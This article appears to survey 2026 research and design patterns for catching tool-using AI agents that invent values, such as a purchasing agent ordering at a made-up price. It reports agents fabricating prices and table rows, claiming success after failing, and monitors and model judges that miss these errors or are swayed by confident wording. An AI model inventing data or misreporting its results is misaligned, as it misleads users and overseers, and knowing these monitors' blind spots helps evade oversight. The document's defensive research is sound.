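The check needs a record of each tool call, and the model must not be able to alter that record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes software that writes a receipt for every tool call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and the main facts returned. The software signs each receipt with a key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that never ran. The model then labels each claim in its answer with a receipt number, and the software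 checks the claim against that receipt.

Basu tested this on 1,800 written scenarios, planting an error in 1,200 of them. The software caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. It may do worse on errors that models make themselves. It also accepts a claim that there are no records whenever the receipt shows zero results, so if a broken search returned nothing, the receipt would be valid and the software would accept a false claim.

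Matching the number alone is too weak a test. If the agent had earlier looked up part 7713 at $4.18, that number would appear in a payload and could support an order for part 7731. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore count evidence only if it concerns the exact record that the action changes. A $49.99 amount read from one charge does not support a refund of another, even if both charges are $49.99.

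Agents often fall short of this standard. Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 656 cases. The combinations handled between 37.7% and 67.2% of the cases correctly, and Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code did best. Scores were much higher, from 77.9% to 97.7%, in the 86 cases where a model only had to judge a proposed action. When the agents had to look things up themselves, they often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the evidence.

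A check on the purchasing agent's order might look like this:

```
function price_has_source(order):
    reply = log.find(order.price_call)         # the call that gave the price
    return reply exists
       and reply.tool is "price_service"
       and reply.part is order.part            # same part
       and reply.price is order.unit_price     # same value
       and reply is under 10 minutes old       # still current
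```

The last line is there because a fact can change between the lookup and the action. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks someone's calendar early in a conversation and books a meeting much later. The paper recommends checking the calendar again just before booking.

The program also has to recognise the same value in different formats. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a flight-booking run in which the tool returned a departure time of 23:00 and the agent told the customer 5:00 PM. The benchmark still gave the run full marks. A provenance check should accept 11:00 PM for this flight and reject 5:00 PM.

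Some values need no source, because the agent is supposed to write them. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) limits the check to values that should come from the context. In an order, the check would cover the part, quantity, price and delivery address, but not a note to the supplier.

Calculated values need their own rule. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a scheme in which a value computed from several others keeps a record of all their sources and takes the lowest trust level among them. Multiplying a real quantity by an untrusted price would therefore give an untrusted total.

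The record is also useful after a mistake. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, recommends linking each tool output to whatever later used it. A company that discovered one bad price could then find every order based on it.

### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor for the agents in RetryRealistic and repeated their full set of runs with it. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times per run. The final answer then goes through four stages:

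1. **Match.** A program picks out the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restate.** If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to state its result and checks again on the next turn.
3. **Recompute.** If the task calls for a sum, average or count, the program calculates it from the rows the tools returned and rejects a different result. This happens before the match stage can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any payload.
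4. **Topic check.** The stronger model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its answer once. A mistaken rejection therefore need not cost a correct answer.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without topic check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
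| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The two Llama models improved the most, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 19% correct to 39% and Llama 3.1 70B from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The recompute stage misinterpreted some tasks, such as those that required a converted total, and rejected correct answers to them. The step-by-step reviews added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 agent steps. Some of the improvement may be due to the stronger model's advice.

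This monitor would not protect the purchasing agent without changes. The match stage rejects an answer only if none of its values has a source, so "400 units at $4.18" would pass if any tool had returned the number 400. The check also comes too late, because the monitor examines the final answer after the order tool has run. The order tool's confirmation might repeat the $4.18, which would then appear in a tool output. A company should check each value separately before the order call.

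### Why truncated data passes

On partial data, the full monitor only reduced fabrication from 38.3% to 32.1% of runs. Without the topic check, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no monitor.

The monitor intervenes only after an error, and a truncated result contains no error. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never intervened.

Recomputing the answer doesn't help either. The agent that reported revenue of 32,000 from half a table had added its rows correctly, so a program that adds the same rows also gets 32,000, and the answer passes the check.

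A provenance check compares an answer with the data the tool returned, so it cannot detect missing data without separate information. For a database table, a second query could supply the total row count that the wrapper's completeness test needs.

### Why confident wording misleads a model judge

A company with no simple program to check an agent's work may ask another model to read the log and decide whether the agent finished the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well this method detects agents that claim success after failing. The main data were 9,876 published runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, shop and telecoms customers. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those.

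Advani scored each detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, under its best instructions | 0.545 |
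| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the full task specification | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the agent's closing message removed | 0.640 |
| Text classifier using decision trees | 0.825 |
| Text classifier using logistic regression | 0.849 |

None of the five judges scored above 0.65 under any instructions. The classifiers, which are much simpler, count words and word pairs, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled runs which ones tend to accompany false success. The scores in the table come from tasks that were not in the classifiers' training data.

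The judges treated confident wording as evidence that the agent had completed the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with claims like "your refund of $245 has been processed" as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs where the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had actually happened. The classifiers were trained on examples checked against the database, so they could learn which phrases often accompany a false claim.

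The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because Advani identified false successes partly by searching closing messages for words such as "successfully". But hiding the 30 main trigger words hardly changed the results. In a second test, on coding agents, the labels did not depend on the agents' wording. The best judge scored 0.54, and a classifier that read only the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95.

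A company could use such a classifier to choose which logs a person should read. When Advani flagged the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, the decision-tree classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, and that share would grow if false successes were rarer than the 7% in this test. Classifiers trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, scored only about 0.7, so a company would need its own labelled examples. The classifiers also learn patterns of language, so they cannot check whether a part costs $6.90 or $4.18.

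### Letting code carry the value

A developer can also design the order tool so that the model never writes a price. The model passes a reference to an earlier lookup, and code fills in the value:

```
get_quote(part = "7731")                  # returns the reference "q-118"
order(part = "7731", quantity = 400, price_from = "q-118")
```

The order tool has no field where the model could put $4.18. Its code looks up q-118, finds a null and refuses the order. The code also has to apply the $5 limit, because the model may never see the price.

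Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, gives a general rule for this design, that a component that can fabricate may influence which question a system answers but never which value it returns. For an agent, this means a model may influence which action is proposed but never which one is executed. In Wu's design, a model turns a request into one of a fixed set of questions, the user confirms the question, and ordinary code computes the answer. The system declines any request that fits none of its questions, which makes it reliable but means it answers fewer requests. Wu led development of such a system at Apple, where it ran for two years, but gives no performance figures.

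In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Hoang measured how much data a model corrupts when it retypes it. An AI travel agent received real flight lists and a fixed instruction to present them. Hoang ran 50 queries in each of four formats. In the three formats where the model rewrote the list, it corrupted 11% to 13% of the cells. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, although no tool had failed.

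In the fourth format, code sent the rows straight to the user's screen while the model wrote the accompanying text. Every cell was correct because the model could not change them. This format was also 3.8 times faster than having the model write a text table.

Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, also compared the two designs in longer conversations, where users narrowed down a list of flights. When code carried the data, results were fully correct in 92.3% of 339 turns, compared with 45.7% when the model rewrote the list. The difference grew with longer lists. In a separate test, the rewriting model was right in 83% of runs with five rows and 6% with 100, while the code-carried version made no mistakes.

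Some runs also produced silent fallbacks. In 19 turns, the model had no flights to show because an earlier search had never run, and it invented tables averaging 1.4 rows. When the search had not run in the code-carried version, the user saw an empty table.

The code-carried version still failed in 26 turns. In 22 of them, the model chose the wrong filter, so the user saw the wrong selection of real flights. The purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by passing `q-117`, a real price for another part, so the order code should also check that the price is for the part being ordered.

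Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs the travel agent. The study's correct answers also came from the same filtering code that the code-carried version uses, so a bug in that code would count only against the rewriting version.

### Gates at the order

A gate is a check in code that can refuse a proposed action. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four gates to an airline agent whose tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. One gate read the booking and refused any cancellation that the fare rules did not allow. The agent then received the reason for the refusal and could try something else.

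GPT-4o mini succeeded in 42.0% of trials with the gates, up from 29.6% without them. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many trials. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Only 5% of another gate's refusals were correct, so a company should measure each gate separately. Gates added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced the rules.

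If one of these gates crashed, the request went through. That kept faulty gates from blocking good requests in the experiment, but a company making purchases should usually block the request when a gate crashes. Otherwise, the same outage that makes the price unavailable could also crash the gate, and the purchase would go through unchecked.

Securities markets have long required checks on automated orders. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a market. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size, or duplication of another order. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer whose program sends the orders.

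The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to set price bands, caps on the value and volume of each order, and a limit on how many times a strategy can run before a member of staff has to re-enable it. A limit like this would be useful for a purchasing agent, which might invent dozens of prices in an hour during an outage. The regulation doesn't cover a company buying parts, but the company can copy the controls.

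Payment protocols for agents offer another way to fix the price. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google published in September 2025, the merchant signs a cart listing the exact items and price, and a buyer who is present also signs it to approve it. A buyer who will be absent signs instructions in advance, which can include a price limit. The agent cannot change either document without invalidating the signature.

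In the purchasing agent's case, the supplier's cart would show $6.90 a unit. A buyer who was present would see that price, and a $5 limit in signed instructions would rule out the purchase. But if the limit appeared only in the agent's prompt, the signed documents would not forbid the purchase.

### The order for 400 parts, gate by gate

Suppose the company last paid $4.50 for the part and caps each order at 500 units. The agent tries to order 400 units at its invented price of $4.18.

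| Gate | What happens to the order | Delay and good orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | Stopped, because no payload contains $4.18 | Milliseconds; blocks a real price in a format the program can't read |
| Fresh quote from the supplier | Stopped, because the price is $6.90 | One more call; blocks every order while the supplier's system is down |
| Limit order at $5 | The supplier's system refuses to sell | Almost no delay; blocks only orders above the limit |
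| Price band, within 20% of the last price paid | Passes, because $4.18 is between $3.60 and $5.40 | Almost no delay; blocks orders after a real change in price |
| Size cap of 500 units | Passes | Almost no delay; blocks unusually large orders |
| Dry run | Stopped, because the total is $2,760 and the limit allows $2,000 | One more call |
| Cancellation window | Passes, then cancelled if a program reads the supplier's confirmation | No delay if the supplier ships later anyway |
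| Human approval showing only the price | Probably passes | Minutes or hours |
| Human approval showing the source | Probably stopped, because the source field is empty | Minutes or hours |

Code has to read the fresh quote from the system that holds the true price. If the code queries the broken price service again, it will get another null and should reject the order. A quote can also go out of date before the order arrives, so the company should either use a quote that the supplier guarantees for a few minutes or combine the quote with a limit order.

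A limit order tells the supplier the highest price the company will pay. It is the cheapest protection in the table, and it works even if nobody notices that the agent invented a price. If the true price were $4.90, the order would go through at $4.90, as the company's rule allows. But a limit order doesn't reveal that the price service is broken, so the company still needs to log the null. Many actions also have no equivalent safeguard. For example, a hospital can't set a limit that makes it safe to act on an invented allergy history.

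The price band would not catch the invented price of $4.18 because that price is plausible. It might also later block a genuine quote of $6.90 for parts that a manager urgently needs and has agreed to pay for. A band is better at catching misplaced decimal points, and it would have stopped B2C2's fallback price of 250 times the market rate.

A size cap limits the loss without preventing the mistake. If the cap were 100 units, the company would spend $690 on the first order instead of $2,760. The agent might then split the purchase into four orders, so the company should also cap the daily total. A cap on the order's value is reliable only if the program uses the real price. If the program used $4.18, it would calculate a total of $1,672, and a $2,000 cap would allow the order.

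In a dry run, the supplier's order system calculates the final total without committing to the purchase. This catches a wrong price only if the system uses its own price. If it multiplies the agent's $4.18 by 400, it will return the same wrong total.

A cancellation window helps the company only if a person or program checks the order before the window closes. A program could compare the $6.90 in the supplier's confirmation with the $5 limit within seconds. Without that comparison, the window may close before anyone looks at the order.

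Human approval takes more staff time than any other gate. If the company places 200 orders a day and each takes two minutes to review, approvals take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, so the company can limit them to large orders that it could not reverse. The earlier experiments with reviewers showed that people who can't see the payload tend to accept a plausible answer, so the approval screen should show where the price came from and when.

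For this purchase, a limit order and a fresh quote would be a sensible minimum. The limit prevents the overpayment, and the quote shows that the agent's price was wrong.

### Breaking tools on purpose before release

A company can test these defences by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking tools, as the experiments above did. For the purchasing agent, a tester would replace the price service with a program that returns each of the eight failed payloads, and the order tool with a dummy that records orders without sending them. The tester should judge the test by the dummy tool's records, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

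Testing also needs to cover failures of the order tool. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault in which an airline's system reports that it has changed a booking without changing it. An agent could discover this by reading the booking again. The equivalent test for the purchasing agent is an order tool that returns "ok" without placing an order. If the agent then tells the buyer that the parts are on their way, it needs a step that looks up the order before it reports success.

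Testers should also record when the agent saw evidence against the false data. Across 1,191 runs with injected faults, He and colleagues found 44 in which an agent relied on the false data and contrary evidence appeared at some point. In 27 of these, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the affected information, so the agent had not ignored a warning. These cases call for an earlier check, but an agent that carries on after seeing the evidence needs a gate that can stop it.

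A few clean test runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Sethi and colleagues found dishonest answers after 8.1% of empty results. An agent with that failure rate would pass 20 independent tests 18% of the time (0.919²⁰). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a company needs 299 clean runs in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Each type of failure needs its own set of runs, and the company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

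The gates also need to be tested. A tester can take the supplier's quote system offline, or make it return a null, and confirm that the order stops. Tests written in advance will miss some failures, so the company should save the payload from every real failure it finds in its logs and add it to the test set.
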